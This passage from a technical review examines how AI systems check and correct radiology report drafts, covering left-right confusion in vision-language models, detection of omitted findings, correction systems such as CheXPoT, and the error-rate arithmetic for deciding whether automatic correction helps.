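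The researchers suggest that CT reports use more standardised anatomical terms and conventions, which may be closer to the text the models learned from. That could explain the gap between CT and MRI, but it fits less well with the X-ray results, which were nearly as good as the CT results. GPT-4.1 detected more of the inappropriate recommendations in MRI reports (79.8%) than in CT reports (72.1%), so MRI reports were not harder in every respect.

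Alternatively, the altered MRI reports may have contained fewer clues. When an inserted error moves a brain lesion from right to left, a careful reader can find the contradiction if a later sentence still places the lesion on the right. If no other sentence mentions the side, the altered report is as coherent as the original. The radiologists who vetted the errors confirmed that all were detectable, but they already knew what the errors were. Without a count of the altered reports that still mentioned the original location, the 49.0% can't be read as a pure measure of how well GPT-4.1 finds contradictions.

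### What ATARI's accuracy measures

A checker that also receives the image could in principle catch all three kinds of side error. Weng and colleagues describe one such checker, a prototype called ATARI, as based on a multimodal GPT-4 model. *Assessing Laterality Errors in Radiology* tested ATARI on 237 of the reports that mPower had flagged, about half of which contained real errors and half of which were false alarms.

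ATARI's published accuracy measures only how well it avoids false alarms. It correctly found no side error in 115 of 118 reports (97.4%) using the text alone, and in 116 (98.3%) using the image, either with the text or alone. A difference of one report is too small to show that the image helped.

The abstract gives no detection rate for the real errors, and a checker that approved every report would have scored 100% on the false alarms while missing every real error. The conclusion that ATARI outperformed mPower also needs care, because mPower had, by definition, got all 118 of those reports wrong. The test does support a narrower role for ATARI, as a second check that removes false alarms from another tool's list. It cannot show how ATARI would perform on a draft whose text is consistent but doesn't match the image, because mPower had flagged the reports for mismatches within the text.

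### Why vision-language models confuse left and right

Telling left from right is difficult partly because radiologists view a standard chest X-ray or CT slice as if they were facing the patient, so the patient's right side appears on the left of the image. A model has to learn this reversal and identify images that do not follow it.

Models can also answer from typical anatomy without using the image. In *Your other Left!*, Wolf, Hillenhagen and colleagues (2025) tested this with randomly rotated and flipped abdominal CT slices. They asked GPT-4o and three other models questions such as "Is the liver to the right of the stomach?" and told them to rely on the image. All four were right about half the time, no better than guessing.

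GPT-4o's answers to the left-right questions matched the image in 50.6% of cases but the usual arrangement of the organs in 75.7%, so they were not random. When the researchers marked the organs with letters and asked about the letters, its accuracy rose above 85%. GPT-4o could judge relative positions, but the names of the organs seem to have biased its answers towards the usual arrangement.

Some of the model's "wrong" answers may have correctly described the patient's left and right, which stay the same when an image is flipped. This cannot fully explain the errors, because accuracy was also around 50% when questions about above and below were included. For a checker, the danger is greatest in patients with unusual anatomy, such as those born with mirrored organs. Typical anatomy does not help a checker determine the side of a pneumothorax or a nodule, which can occur on either side.

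Training may add to the problem. Developers often enlarge a set of training images by adding mirrored copies. If they don't also swap "left" and "right" in the accompanying reports, the model learns that the two words are interchangeable. This cause is plausible, but none of these experiments tested it. An older paper, *What's left can't be right* (2023), reports that larger versions of CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, were no better at telling left from right, which suggests that increasing model size alone does not fix the problem.

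Newer models vary widely in how often they confuse left and right. In *Why Does Grounding Hurt Medical VQA?*, Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026) asked models to draw a box around structures with a named side, such as "left kidney", and counted how many of each model's 56 boxes landed in the wrong half of the image. The count was 0 for GPT-5.5, 3 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 18 for Gemini 3 Flash and 42 for GPT-5.1. GPT-5.1 had done far better than Gemini 3 Flash on HalluCXR's questions about whether a finding was present, so a model that is good at recognising findings is not necessarily good at placing them.

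GPT-5.1's 75% error rate is worse than guessing, which suggests that it usually took the left of the image for the patient's left. A consistent reversal might be easy to correct. GPT-5.5 made no left-right errors, but it often failed to locate the structure. Its boxes overlapped the correct ones by only 0.24 on average, compared with 0.10 for a box always placed in the centre.

When Chen and colleagues zoomed in on the finding by cropping each image to the correct region, GPT-5.5's accuracy on yes-or-no and other short-answer questions about anatomy fell from 84.8% to 66.8%. They think the crop removed the surrounding anatomy that models use to work out, among other things, which side the image shows.

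Even a model that usually names the correct side may not do so reliably. Khoramfar, Dousti and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Diagnostic Robustness of Vision-Language Models Under Visual and Textual Perturbations*, gave models brain MRI scans from 90 patients with tumours and asked which side the tumour was on. They then reversed the order of the slices without mirroring the images, so the correct answer stayed the same. GPT-5.4 switched between left and right in 15.1% of cases on one type of MRI and 20.5% on another. Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 2.2% and 0%. The test measured consistency, not accuracy, but when a model gives opposite sides for the same tumour, at least one answer is wrong.

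The weakness extends beyond medical images. *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (2026) tested 18 models on questions about photographs of birds. When they named the correct body part, 17 of the 18 did no better than chance at saying which side it was on. Stronger models more often chose the correct part on the wrong side, because they had learned to rule out the wrong body parts but not the wrong side.

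Detecting a side error that conflicts only with the image therefore remains unsolved, and for AI drafts this is probably the most important of the three problems. A generator that misreads the side can repeat the mistake in every sentence, and an order for a chest X-ray usually doesn't specify a side. In the invented case, the left pneumothorax appears on the right of the image. A checker that ignored the display convention would label it a right pneumothorax and approve the draft.

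## Omitted findings

The draft for the invented patient omits the nodule in the right lung. If the nodule is cancer, this could be the most harmful of the draft's errors, because nothing in the text would prompt the treating doctor to look for it. Comparing the findings with the impression cannot reveal the omission, because the nodule is in neither section.

Omitted findings are arguably the hardest kind of error to check. When a report says "enlarged heart", a checker has a sentence to test. When a report misses a nodule, there is no such sentence, so the checker has to search the image itself for anything that might be there, and no list of possible findings is complete. Good reports also leave out a great deal, so the checker has to distinguish acceptable omissions from errors.

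A checker can test an image for a finding the report never mentions, such as a nodule, in the same way it tests for one the report does mention, such as an enlarged heart. Detecting that the report lacks the finding is easy. In the RAD-LINTER test by Cheng and colleagues, when the image classifier gave a finding a high score and the report denied or never mentioned it, RAD-LINTER detected the mismatch in 97.4% of cases and the simple keyword program in 98.2%. The hard part, as with unsupported findings, is getting a reliable score from the image.

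A checker can catch some omissions from text alone. If last year's report describes a nodule, or the doctor ordered the X-ray to follow one up, comparing that text with the draft is enough to show that the draft doesn't mention the nodule. This method cannot catch the omission of a nodule that nobody has seen before.

The open-ended list is a more serious obstacle, but a hospital can shorten it with a structured template, which gives the report a fixed entry for each organ or question. According to *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* (Yi, Chen and colleagues, 2026), templates make reports more complete but take longer to fill in, which has slowed their adoption. The extra time matters less when software fills them in. A template can also turn an omission into a false statement, such as "Lungs: no nodule", which is no better for the patient but gives the checker a sentence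 to test.

For some uses, a checker only has to detect one type of finding. For example, an emergency department that wants to avoid missing brain haemorrhages at night needs a checker that detects haemorrhage, even if it ignores everything else on the scan.

### Ways to look for what is missing

The most common approach compares an image classifier's output with the text. Topff, Steltenpool and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs*, tested a commercial product of this kind, ChestEye Quality from the company Oxipit:

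1. An image model estimates the probability of each finding and highlights the suspicious area.
2. A rule-based program extracts the findings that the report mentions.
3. The software lists every finding that the image model detected and the report lacks.
4. A radiologist employed by Oxipit reviews the list and returns the relevant cases to the hospital.

A second approach is to have another generator write a report from the same image and compare the two texts. This does not need a preset list, but it can recover only findings that the second generator reports. In the Seoul comparison, MAIRA-2 reported 8 of the 112 nodules or masses and AIRead reported 41. If MAIRA-2 had written the drafts and AIRead the second reports, the comparison would have recovered between 33 and 41 of MAIRA-2's 104 omissions. With the roles reversed, it would have recovered at most 8 of AIRead's omissions. Any false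 finding in the second report would also look like an omission from the draft.

A checker can find omissions by comparing the draft with a checklist for that type of examination. For a chest X-ray in intensive care, the list might include the tip of every tube and any air around the lungs. For an abdominal CT, it might include the spine and the lowest part of the lungs. The checker can flag missing items from the text alone, but it needs the image to verify that an item reported as normal is normal.

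Dedicated detectors search for a single finding, such as a haemorrhage or a fracture. Developers can train each on thousands of examples, and hospitals already use many of them. Some systems combine several detectors. Yi and colleagues describe RadFabric, which coordinates 14 specialised chest X-ray models and two vision-language models, but they note that no such system has had a prospective trial at several hospitals.

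### What a fixed list leaves out

A checker with a fixed list of findings cannot flag the omission of anything outside that list. The table compares three lists for chest X-rays: RAD-LINTER's nine findings, the 14 labels that the scoring tool CheXbert uses (one of which is "no finding"), and the seven findings that could trigger a review in the study by Topff and colleagues.

| Finding left out of the report | RAD-LINTER | CheXbert labels | ChestEye Quality |
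|---|---|---|---|
| Lung nodule | Covered | Covered, as a lung lesion | Covered |
| Fluid around the lung | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
| Rib fracture | Not covered | Covered, as a fracture | Covered |
| Free air under the diaphragm, a possible sign of a perforated bowel | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |
| Tube with its tip in the wrong place | Not covered | Only whether a device is present | Covered |
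| Dislocated shoulder | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

In the Mayo Clinic data behind MAIRA-X, 7.7% of lines and tubes were misplaced. The 14 labels could not measure how well MAIRA-X reported misplacement, so Sharma and colleagues built a separate evaluation for nine types of device. It records each device's type, tip position and change since the last X-ray, and whether the placement is correct.

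A tool can also miss a finding it was built to detect if the scan is of the wrong type. Troutt, Huynh and colleagues (2025), in *Efficacy of an Automated Pulmonary Embolism (PE) Detection Algorithm*, tested a product designed for CT scans ordered for suspected pulmonary embolism, a clot in the arteries of the lungs. It found 8 of 15 emboli on such scans but only 1 of 7 on chest CTs ordered for other reasons. The numbers are small, and radiologists in training set the reference standard, but a drop is expected because routine scans show the lung arteries less clearly and the clots tend to be smaller.

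At a Dublin hospital that had installed an embolism detector, the software failed to analyse 21.3% of eligible scans, largely because of a fault in how the hospital's system selected and routed them. Three of the 35 patients with an unsuspected embolism were among those whose scans it did not analyse (O'Herlihy, Gorman and colleagues, 2026, *Incidental pulmonary embolism detection on routine contrast-enhanced computed tomography*).

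### Running image AI against signed reports

The best real-world evidence on omissions comes from studies that run image AI on past scans, compare its output with the radiologists' reports, and have other radiologists settle the disagreements. Topff and colleagues did this with chest X-rays from two Dutch hospitals.

Two studies tested algorithms for detecting haemorrhage on head CTs. *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms* (Järlevi, Lindbom and colleagues, 2026) used scans from a Stockholm emergency hospital, where an on-call radiologist, usually a resident, reads each scan and a specialist rereads it within a few days. *Diagnostic performance and confidence of an optimized deep-learning algorithm* (Tombach, Krompaß and colleagues, 2026) compared a Siemens prototype with final reports that a specialist had already supervised.

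The other two studies concern findings the doctor had not asked about. *Evaluation of AI-based detection of incidental pulmonary emboli* (2025) covers emboli on CT scans of the heart. *Clinical Validation of Commercial AI Software* (Mathew, Pearce and colleagues, 2025) covers collapsed vertebrae on chest and abdominal CTs of outpatients in Toronto.

| Study | Scans | Omissions recovered | Flags that were wrong or unimportant |
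|---|---|---|---|
| Topff and colleagues | 25,104 chest X-rays | 35 | 5,254 |
| Järlevi and colleagues, Aidoc | 3,902 head CTs | 17 of the first reader's 24 | 39 |
| Järlevi and colleagues, two other products | The same scans | 3 of 24 each | 94 and 105 |
| Tombach and colleagues | 2,960 head CTs | 12 | 101 |
| *Evaluation of AI-based detection of incidental pulmonary emboli* | 1,534 heart CTs | 10 | 7 |
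| Mathew and colleagues, more sensitive setting | 590 chest and abdominal CTs | 60 of 68 | About five in six flags |

Aidoc's result is the strongest case for a narrow checker. It recovered most of the haemorrhages that the first reader had missed, and six of the eight that both readers had missed. It raised 39 false alarms in almost 4,000 scans, few enough for a radiologist to review easily. But performance depended heavily on the product. The other two products each recovered only three of the first reader's misses, though they too were cleared for sale in Europe and the United States.

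AI raises more false alarms on more difficult scans. *AI-assisted hemorrhage detection following endovascular stroke treatment* (2026) covers 495 head CTs of patients who had just had a clot removed from a brain artery. Routine reports missed 8.1% of the haemorrhages and the AI missed 4.1%, but the AI wrongly flagged 15.4% of the scans that had none.

A checker that compares images with reports can misread either, and both kinds of error were behind the seven mistaken flags on heart CTs. In five cases, the AI mistook something else for an embolus. In the other two, the radiologist had reported the embolus, but the program that read the reports missed it.

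These studies counted what AI could have recovered from past scans. Its effect once a hospital starts using it is less clear. Radiologists at a Dublin hospital reported unsuspected emboli on 0.35% of routine CTs before the hospital installed the detector and 0.63% afterwards. The detector flagged 21 of the 35 later cases, and radiologists reported the other 14 without its help. O'Herlihy and colleagues think the software may have prompted radiologists to examine the lung arteries more carefully, so the detector's flags may not explain the whole rise.

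*Fracture Detection on Bone Radiographs* (2026) reports no such gain. On night shifts covered by orthopaedic doctors, the hospital recalled 26 of 13,813 patients because of a fracture before it introduced AI and 25 of 14,842 afterwards. Recalls were already so rare that even a useful tool might not have measurably reduced them.

All of these systems checked doctors' work rather than AI drafts. MAIRA-X's reports had omissions more often than the originals did, so a larger share of a checker's flags should point to real omissions when it checks drafts. The benefit of each flag is harder to estimate. The omissions that Topff and colleagues confirmed had already got past a radiologist, whereas a radiologist who has yet to review a draft might add a missing nodule without any prompt if they read the image properly.

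### Which omissions are acceptable

The software in Topff and colleagues' study flagged 5,289 X-rays, about one in five. Oxipit's radiologist dismissed all but 47 of them, spending about three seconds on each. The hospitals' radiologists confirmed omissions in 35 of the remaining 47, or one for every 151 flags.

Many of the dismissed flags were mistakes by the image model. In others, the model had detected a real finding that the report covered in general terms. In a random sample of flagged cases, 17.8% of the reports used phrases such as "known extensive disease", which can include a nodule without naming it. The study does not give separate totals for mistakes and acceptable omissions, so it is unclear which caused more of the work.

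The hospitals rejected 12 cases at the last stage, seven because the finding was not clearly there, three because it was already known and had not changed, and two because it did not matter. Oxipit's radiologist had no access to earlier images, so could not have recognised that three of the findings were already known. A checker for AI drafts would need the patient's earlier scans and reports for the same reason.

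Disagreement between an AI system and a report is even weaker evidence of an omission when it includides differences over details such as a nodule's size or type. Sodhi-Kalra, Jha and Digumarthy (2026), in *AI in Lung Nodules on Chest CT*, compared a detector's output with 650 reports on the presence, number, size, type and location of nodules. The two disagreed in 546 cases, and a senior chest radiologist sided with the original report in all but two. By that radiologist's judgment, a checker that flagged every disagreement would have raised almost nothing but false alarms. However, the reporting radiologists had seen the AI's output, so any nodule it helped them find was already in the report, and the study can't show how many omissions the detector would have caught on its own.

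In *Worthwhile or Not*, Mueller, Schmidt and colleagues (2025) used a detector to search 1,761 brain MRIs from a Munich hospital for aneurysms, weak bulges in an artery that can burst. The original reports had left out 86% to 94% of the suspected aneurysms, depending on the department, but most of them were small or doubtful. The detector raised an alert on 22% of the scans. The researchers estimated that a hospital would have to screen 22 patients to prompt one follow-up examination and 221 to find one aneurysm that might need treatment. About ten patients would have further tests, and probably some anxiety, for each one who might benefit.

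Spinal fractures show why a checker needs a severity threshold as well as a list of findings. In *Deep learning-driven incidental detection of vertebral fractures in cancer patients* (2025), radiologists' reports omitted the fractures in 364 of 436 patients. Nearly all the unreported fractures were mild or moderate, and researchers disagree about whether a mild fracture, on its own, predicts further fractures. But the reports also omitted 10 of 30 severe fractures, and two specialists judged that nine of those cases would have qualified for vertebroplasty, in which a doctor injects cement into the collapsed bone.

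Mathew and colleagues tested two thresholds for flagging vertebral fractures. When the software flagged any vertebra that had lost more than 20% of its height, it flagged 395 of 590 patients and found 92% of the fractures. With the threshold raised to 25%, it flagged 137 patients and found 78%. The right threshold depends on the hospital. One with an osteoporosis clinic may want mild fractures flagged, while another may have nobody to follow them up.

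Deciding which omissions are acceptable is the only one of the three difficulties that better image reading alone will not remove. A perfect detector would find aneurysms and mild fractures that many radiologists leave out, and someone would still have to decide whether to report them.

### Why omissions are undercounted

A test that scores drafts against radiologists' reports cannot detect a finding that both omit. For example, a draft that omitted every suspected aneurysm would have matched the Munich reports almost perfectly.

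Comparing image AI with signed reports reduces the problem but does not remove it, because studies usually re-examine only the cases where the two disagree. In Stockholm, both radiologists and all three products found no haemorrhage on 3,517 scans, and Järlevi and colleagues counted these as normal without re-examining them. *Independent Evaluation of a Commercial AI Software for Incidental Findings* (2025) covers 5,042 CT scans, but researchers re-read only 2.2% of those the AI had marked as free of emboli. *The AI implementation gap in trauma radiography* (2026) describes fractures that both the AI and the radiologists had missed, which a review of disagreements alone would not have found.

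Scoring detectors against signed reports also makes them look worse than they are. In *Incidental pulmonary embolism in abdominal CT*, a detector appeared to raise seven false alarms, but when the researchers looked at the images again, they found that three were real emboli the reports had left out.

Some researchers create omissions by deleting a sentence from a correct report. As with other inserted errors, the rest of the text can reveal the deletion. If they delete "8 mm nodule in the right upper lobe" and leave "repeat CT in three months", a checker can detect the omission without seeing the image.

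Even careful deletion can remove only findings that a radiologist saw and wrote down, and these are likely to be easier to see than the ones radiologists miss. Among the 35 omissions that the Dutch hospitals confirmed, 12 of the 25 nodules were smaller than a centimetre, and all six pneumothoraces were small pockets of air at the top of the lung. A checker that recovers every deleted finding might still miss findings this small.

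A more sensitive scan can provide a better reference standard, as CT did for the X-ray reports in Seoul, but relying on it overcounts omissions because some nodules it shows are invisible on the X-ray. To count only real omissions, several radiologists would have to view each X-ray beside the CT and decide which nodules a careful reader could have seen.

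## Correcting an error without adding another

Suppose a checker detects a nodule that a draft report omits. A person or a program still has to write the missing sentence, and that sentence may put the nodule in the wrong lung. If the checker has mistaken a rib for a nodule, the correction adds a false finding to a report that was right about the lungs.

A system can do four different things with a suspected error such as "enlarged heart":

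- **Flagging** marks the words as doubtful and leaves the text alone.
- **Proposing a fix** adds a suggested wording, which the radiologist accepts, changes or rejects.
- **Automatic rewriting** changes the draft without asking anyone.
- **Returning the draft to the generator** makes the generator write the report again, usually with some signal that the first version looked wrong.

*Secure On-Premise Deployment of Open-Weights Large Language Models in Radiology* (2026) includes a prompt that has the model propose changes rather than make them. The model must quote the doubtful passage exactly, mistakes included, and add a short comment. Because it never produces a new version of the report, it cannot alter a correct sentence. Zhou and colleagues likewise prohibited their models from modifying the original report, because the models otherwise tended to "correct" the diagnosis.

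CogRad, the generator with a built-in checker, returns the whole draft for rewriting instead of replacing only the doubtful sentence. Khan and colleagues chose this approach because sentences in a report often depend on each other. For example, a remark that something is stable may refer to a finding two lines earlier. Rewriting the whole draft avoids a mismatch between the corrected sentence and the rest of the report, but it could introduce errors into any of the sentences that were already correct.

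### Why deleting is easier than replacing

To delete a mistaken "enlarged heart", a checker only has to determine whether the heart is enlarged. To correct "right pneumothorax" when the side is wrong, it also has to identify the correct side. To add a nodule the report missed, it has to detect the nodule, identify which part of which lung it is in, and estimate its size. Each detail the checker has to supply could introduce a new error.

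In *MedAutoCorrect*, an early correction system, Asiimwe, Surís and colleagues (2024) inserted errors into chest X-ray reports and trained a model to mark each word fragment as right or wrong, given the image. The system replaces the suspect words with blanks, and a language model that also receives the image fills them in. Filling in a blank means generating a small part of the report, so it carries the same risks as generating the draft. An omitted finding leaves no words to blank out, and the experiments did not include omissions.

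Deleting an incorrect statement is easier than correcting it, but not always safer. In the invented draft, deleting "small right pneumothorax" removes the wrong side but also the pneumothorax, which is real, so a laterality error becomes an omission.

### How CheXPoT corrects a draft

Guo, Ansari and Youssef (2026), in *CheXPoT*, describe a system that mainly deletes. It works on chest X-ray drafts from any generator, in four steps:

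1. **Split the draft into claims.** The software behind the RadGraph score extracts the medical terms, and GPT-4o-mini turns them into short claims, such as "a pleural effusion exists".
2. **Build a table of image evidence.** An image classifier scores the X-ray for CheXbert's 14 labels, and cut-offs turn each score into "present" or "absent". For each label, the table also gives the point in the image that best represents it.
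3. **Run generated code against the table.** GPT-4.1 writes a short program that looks up each claim. It knows how the table is laid out but not what the classifier found, so it cannot tailor the program to the answers. Claims that the program cannot answer drop out.
4. **Rewrite.** GPT-4o-mini receives the draft and the answers, and corrects the draft where they conflict.

The whole process took about nine seconds and cost less than one US cent per report.

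A worked example in the paper shows how much depends on the third step. The draft's claims include a pleural effusion, a chest tube on the right, an unremarkable heart outline and no other abnormalities. The classifier found no effusion, so the program marked that claim false, as intended. The other three claims went less well:

- The program gave no answer about the chest tube, because the table has no row with that name. It does have a row for support devices, which include chest tubes.
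- The classifier found a heart of normal size but a widened mediastinum, the central part of the chest. The program counted either one as an abnormal heart outline, so it marked "unremarkable" as false.
- The program marked "no other abnormalities" as false, because the table listed a fracture and several other findings. Its answer did not name them, so the rewriting model could learn that something was missing but not what.

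The image points did not help with location either, because eight of the 14 labels, including enlarged heart, fracture and support devices, had the same point.

If the classifier read the invented patient's X-ray perfectly, CheXPoT should delete "enlarged heart" and correct "no pneumothorax" in the impression. It would probably leave the pneumothorax listed on the wrong side, because the table does not record sides. It would probably also fail to add the missing nodule, because it only looks up claims that are already in the draft.

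### What CheXPoT's results show

Guo and colleagues tested CheXPoT on MedGemma's draft reports for 4,145 X-rays. They used CheXbert to label the drafts before and after correction, then compared those labels with the ones from the radiologists' reports. Precision is the share of a draft's labels that match the radiologist's report, and recall is the share of the radiologist's labels that the draft includes. Pooled over all 14 labels (the "micro-average"), precision rose from 19.2% to 46.8% and recall from 28.5% to 52.4%.

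The results for individual labels are less encouraging. CheXPoT removed about half of the correct mentions of pneumothorax and pleural effusion. Recall fell from 0.317 to 0.149 for pneumothorax and from 0.441 to 0.223 for pleural effusion.

Pooled recall rose anyway because one of the 14 labels is "No Finding", which marks a report as normal. It accounts for 3,210 of the 5,852 labels in the radiologists' reports. When CheXPoT deletes every abnormality from a draft, the draft gains this label, and recall for "No Finding" rose from 0.145 to 0.672. Taking that label out leaves 2,642 labels for actual findings and devices:

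- **Before correction:** 28.5% of 5,852 is about 1,668 correct labels. About 465 of these were "No Finding" (14.5% of 3,210), which leaves 1,203 of 2,642, or 46%.
- **After correction:** 52.4% of 5,852 is about 3,066 correct labels. About 2,157 of these were "No Finding" (67.2% of 3,210), which leaves 909 of 2,642, or 34%.

By the same calculation, precision rises from about 15% to 22%, much less than the headline suggests. The table below shows the published rates as approximate counts.

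| Label | Correct mentions, before and after | False mentions, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax | 32 → 15 | 344 → 28 |
| Pleural effusion | 196 → 99 | 918 → 164 |
| Enlarged heart | 100 → 66 | 720 → 218 |
| All labels except "No Finding" | 1,200 → 910 | 6,900 → 3,100 |
| "No Finding" | 465 → 2,157 | 105 → 350 |

CheXPoT removed about 13 false mentions for every correct one it lost. Many radiologists might accept that trade for drafts as poor as these. The last row shows a more worrying result. Of the 935 X-rays for which the radiologist's report lacked the "No Finding" label, about 350, more than a third, had drafts that read as normal after correction, compared with about 105 before.

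As a crude comparison, using the same normal template for all 4,145 X-rays, without using the images, would give a pooled precision of 77% and a recall of 55%, both higher than CheXPoT's.

The pattern held for two other generators. On drafts from MAIRA-2, pooled precision rose from 15.6% to 42.1%, but recall for pleural effusion fell from 0.786 to 0.376. On drafts from LLaVA-Med, recall for pneumothorax fell from 0.297 to 0.059. However, CheXPoT added findings as well as deleting them. None of LLaVA-Med's drafts correctly reported edema before correction, but a few did afterward.

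Even the gains may partly reflect how the corrections were scored. The study used CheXbert's labels to train the image classifier, as the reference standard, and to score the corrected drafts. If CheXbert consistently misreads a common phrase, the classifier can learn that mistake, and the scoring can then count it as correct. No radiologist reviewed the corrected reports, and Guo and colleagues call CheXPoT a research prototype until one does.

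### Systems that add findings

Correction systems for CT reports have also tried to recover omissions, and their typical side effect is the opposite of CheXPoT's. In *Learning a Rule Bank to Revise 3D CT Reports with Independent Evidence*, Liang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) start from the fact that image evidence can be wrong, so a conflict with the draft is not enough to justify an edit. A language model proposes rules, such as adding a finding if a classifier's score is high enough and the draft doesn't mention it. The system tests each rule on past cases and keeps those that helped more than they harmed. Each report generator gets its own set of rules because generators make different mistakes. If no rule applies, the draft stays as it is.

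The rules changed 85% of 1,564 drafts from a generator called SelfCue-KD. A score for naming the right abnormalities from a list of 18 rose from 46.2 to 57.7. The team also used GREEN to count errors in the changed drafts. Missing findings fell from 3.32 to 3.01 per report, but false findings rose from 1.22 to 1.71. By this count, the average changed report had slightly more errors after correction than before.

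The rules made far fewer changes with a stronger generator, NV-Reason-CT. They edited 26% of its drafts, and the numbers of missing and false findings each changed by less than 0.1 per report. Liang and colleagues had also looked at the test cases while designing the possible edits, so results on new scans could be worse.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Perception from Generation for Agentic 3D CT Report Generation*, restrict how a draft report can be edited. Their system uses another patient's report that seems to fit the scan as the draft, and an agent asks an image model up to 24 questions about the scan. An editor, Claude Opus 5.5, can then replace or insert sentences, but must cite the answer that supports each edit. All other text stays the same. In training, the agent gained points for questions that exposed a mistake in the draft and lost points when the image model's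 answer would have overturned something correct.

The editing raised the average F1 for 18 findings from 0.439 to 0.535. With GPT-6.1-sol as the editor, the average was 0.534. The two frontier models did almost equally well with the same answers, which suggests that the quality of the image evidence limits the result more than the editor's skill does.

In one of their cases, a 32-year-old man had a suspected lung infection. The editor correctly added an area of infection in the lower left lung that the draft report had missed, but it also replaced a correct statement that there were no enlarged lymph nodes with "Enlarged lymph nodes in pathological dimensions were detected." The editor was following its instructions to let the image model's answers override the draft. When that model reported enlarged lymph nodes, it was right only 48% of the time.

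The edits also made the report inconsistent. The impression mentioned neither the new area of infection nor the lymph nodes, so the correction had created two omissions. A text check after editing could catch these, though it could not establish that the lymph nodes were normal.

### Why text overlap says little about correction

Many studies grade a correction by how closely the corrected report matches the original wording, but a model can score well on this measure while missing many errors. Zou and colleagues tested nine vision-language models on CorBenchX, the collection of 26,326 chest X-ray reports with inserted errors. They asked each model to name the type of error in a report and then write a corrected version. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, detected 50.6% of the errors in reports that contained a single one, yet its corrected reports scored 0.853 out of 1 on BLEU, which measures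 how many short runs of words two texts share.

The high score is possible because a faulty report differs from the correct one by only a phrase. In one CorBenchX example, the inserted error changes "left" to "right" in a report of about 40 words. Returning that report uncorrected would score about 0.94 by the usual formula, higher than o4-mini's average. It would also get a perfect CheXbert score, because CheXbert does not distinguish left from right.

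Scores for the corrected sentence alone are more informative than scores for the whole report, and on this measure o4-mini's BLEU score fell to 0.386. But a low score doesn't prove that a correction is wrong, since a model can state the right finding in other words. When reports contained two or three errors, o4-mini's score for the whole report fell to 0.404, because it paraphrased entire reports instead of changing only the faulty phrases. Some of those paraphrases may have been accurate, but a radiologist would have to reread every sentence to find out.

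CogRad's results show the same gap between wording and accuracy. It had much higher BLEU scores than earlier systems on the larger of Khan and colleagues' two X-ray collections, but its overlap with the radiologists' findings, measured with RadGraph, was only 0.162.

A stricter test is whether the corrected report is safe to use. *HealthAgentBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an AI agent a patient's series of chest X-rays and a report with a corrupted findings section. The agent can zoom in on the images and consult earlier examinations, and it passes only if its corrected report has no clinically significant errors. The best agent, using Claude Opus 5.5, passed 57.3% of the suite's 75 tasks, but those tasks also cover pathology slides and patient records, so this is not a success rate for correcting reports.

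Another option is to have a radiologist judge each correction. In Zhou and colleagues' Wenzhou study of text errors, an experienced radiologist judged 95% of DeepSeek-R1's corrections and 91% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's to be right. Most of the failed corrections involved specialist terms, general conclusions or a radiologist's habits of phrasing.

These rates apply only to errors that the models detected. If DeepSeek-R1 detected 83% of the errors in the smaller set and corrected 95% of those, it fixed about 79% of all the errors there. A model that can repair 95% of the contradictions and wrong words it detects may still be unable to identify which side a pneumothorax is on.

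### When correction does more harm than good

Whether automatic correction helps depends on how many faulty reports it fixes and how many correct ones it spoils. The residual error rate, the share of reports still wrong afterwards, is:

residual error rate = d(1 − sc) + (1 − d)h

Here d is the share of drafts with an error, s is sensitivity, c is the share of detected errors that the system fixes correctly, and h is the share of correct drafts to which it adds an error. The first part of the formula counts the faulty drafts that stay faulty, and the second counts the correct drafts that become faulty.

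Suppose a system checks 1,000 drafts with d = 4.6%, the rate of critical errors in MAIRA-X's reports, and that s = 65% and c = 95%. Of the 46 faulty drafts, it detects about 30 and fixes about 28, which leaves about 18. If it damages none of the 954 correct drafts, the error rate falls from 4.6% to 1.8%. If it damages 1% of them, the rate falls to only 2.7%. If it damages 3%, it spoils about as many reports as it repairs, and the rate stays at about 4.6%.

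The damage cancels the gain when h = dsc/(1 − d). The next table keeps c at 95% and varies d and s. The lower sensitivity is RadFlag's rate for unsupported sentences, and 20% is roughly the share of MAIRA-X's drafts that needed any change.

| Drafts with an error | Errors detected | Damage that cancels the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 4.6% | 65% | 3.0% of correct drafts |
| 4.6% | 28% | 1.3% |
| 20% | 65% | 15.4% |
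| 20% | 28% | 6.7% |

When a generator makes fewer errors, a correction system has fewer to fix, so it must also introduce fewer to be worth using. A system that clearly improves poor drafts could make good ones worse, and a hospital that upgrades its generator would therefore need to test the correction system again.

In Wenzhou, the two best models wrongly flagged 3% to 5% of correct reports, close to the break-even point in the first row. A false flag does damage only if it leads to a harmful change, and some of these flags would have changed only the style. Even so, a false-alarm rate that seems low for a proofreader could be too high for a system that edits unsupervised. When a radiologist rejects a bad suggestion, the false alarm wastes time but the report stays correct.

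The formula treats each report as having one error, but a draft with two errors is still wrong after one is corrected. It also gives every error the same weight, so d and h must cover the same grades of error. If d includes only critical errors, h should include only critical damage.

### Automatic or proposed

Automatic correction makes sense when the available text determines the right wording and a mistaken edit would do little harm. Misspellings and repeated sentences usually meet both conditions. So does the word "unchanged" in a report on a patient with no earlier scan, provided the edit removes only the comparison and keeps the finding.

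Contradictions usually fail this test, because the text alone rarely settles them, so the checker should show both statements to the radiologist.

The evidence supports letting a system propose changes that depend on the image, but not make them without a radiologist's approval. CheXPoT removed about half of the correctly reported pneumothoraces, and the rules for SelfCue-KD added more false findings than they recovered missing ones. A second model cannot yet replace the radiologist's approval, because the models that judged proposed edits in the RADAR test by Sun and colleagues were often wrong. A useful proposal would mark the place in the image that prompted it, so that the radiologist can check it quickly.

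Poor drafts are harder to correct because a radiologist may not want to review dozens of proposed changes to a single report. Removing doubtful statements beforehand could save time, as long as the radiologist can still see them, for instance struck through in the text. The radiologist could then check a wrongly deleted pneumothorax against the X-ray. If a draft goes back to the generator, the system should likewise keep the first version and mark the differences, since a true finding can disappear between versions without anyone deciding to remove it.

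## False alarms and how common errors are

A radiologist who must approve every change a checker proposes spends time on each false alarm, and may stop reading the flags carefully if most are wrong. The number of false alarms per real error depends on both the checker and what share of reports contain errors.

### The same checker at two error rates

Positive predictive value, the share of flags that point to a real error, follows from three other quantities:

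positive predictive value = ds / (ds + (1 − d)(1 − p))

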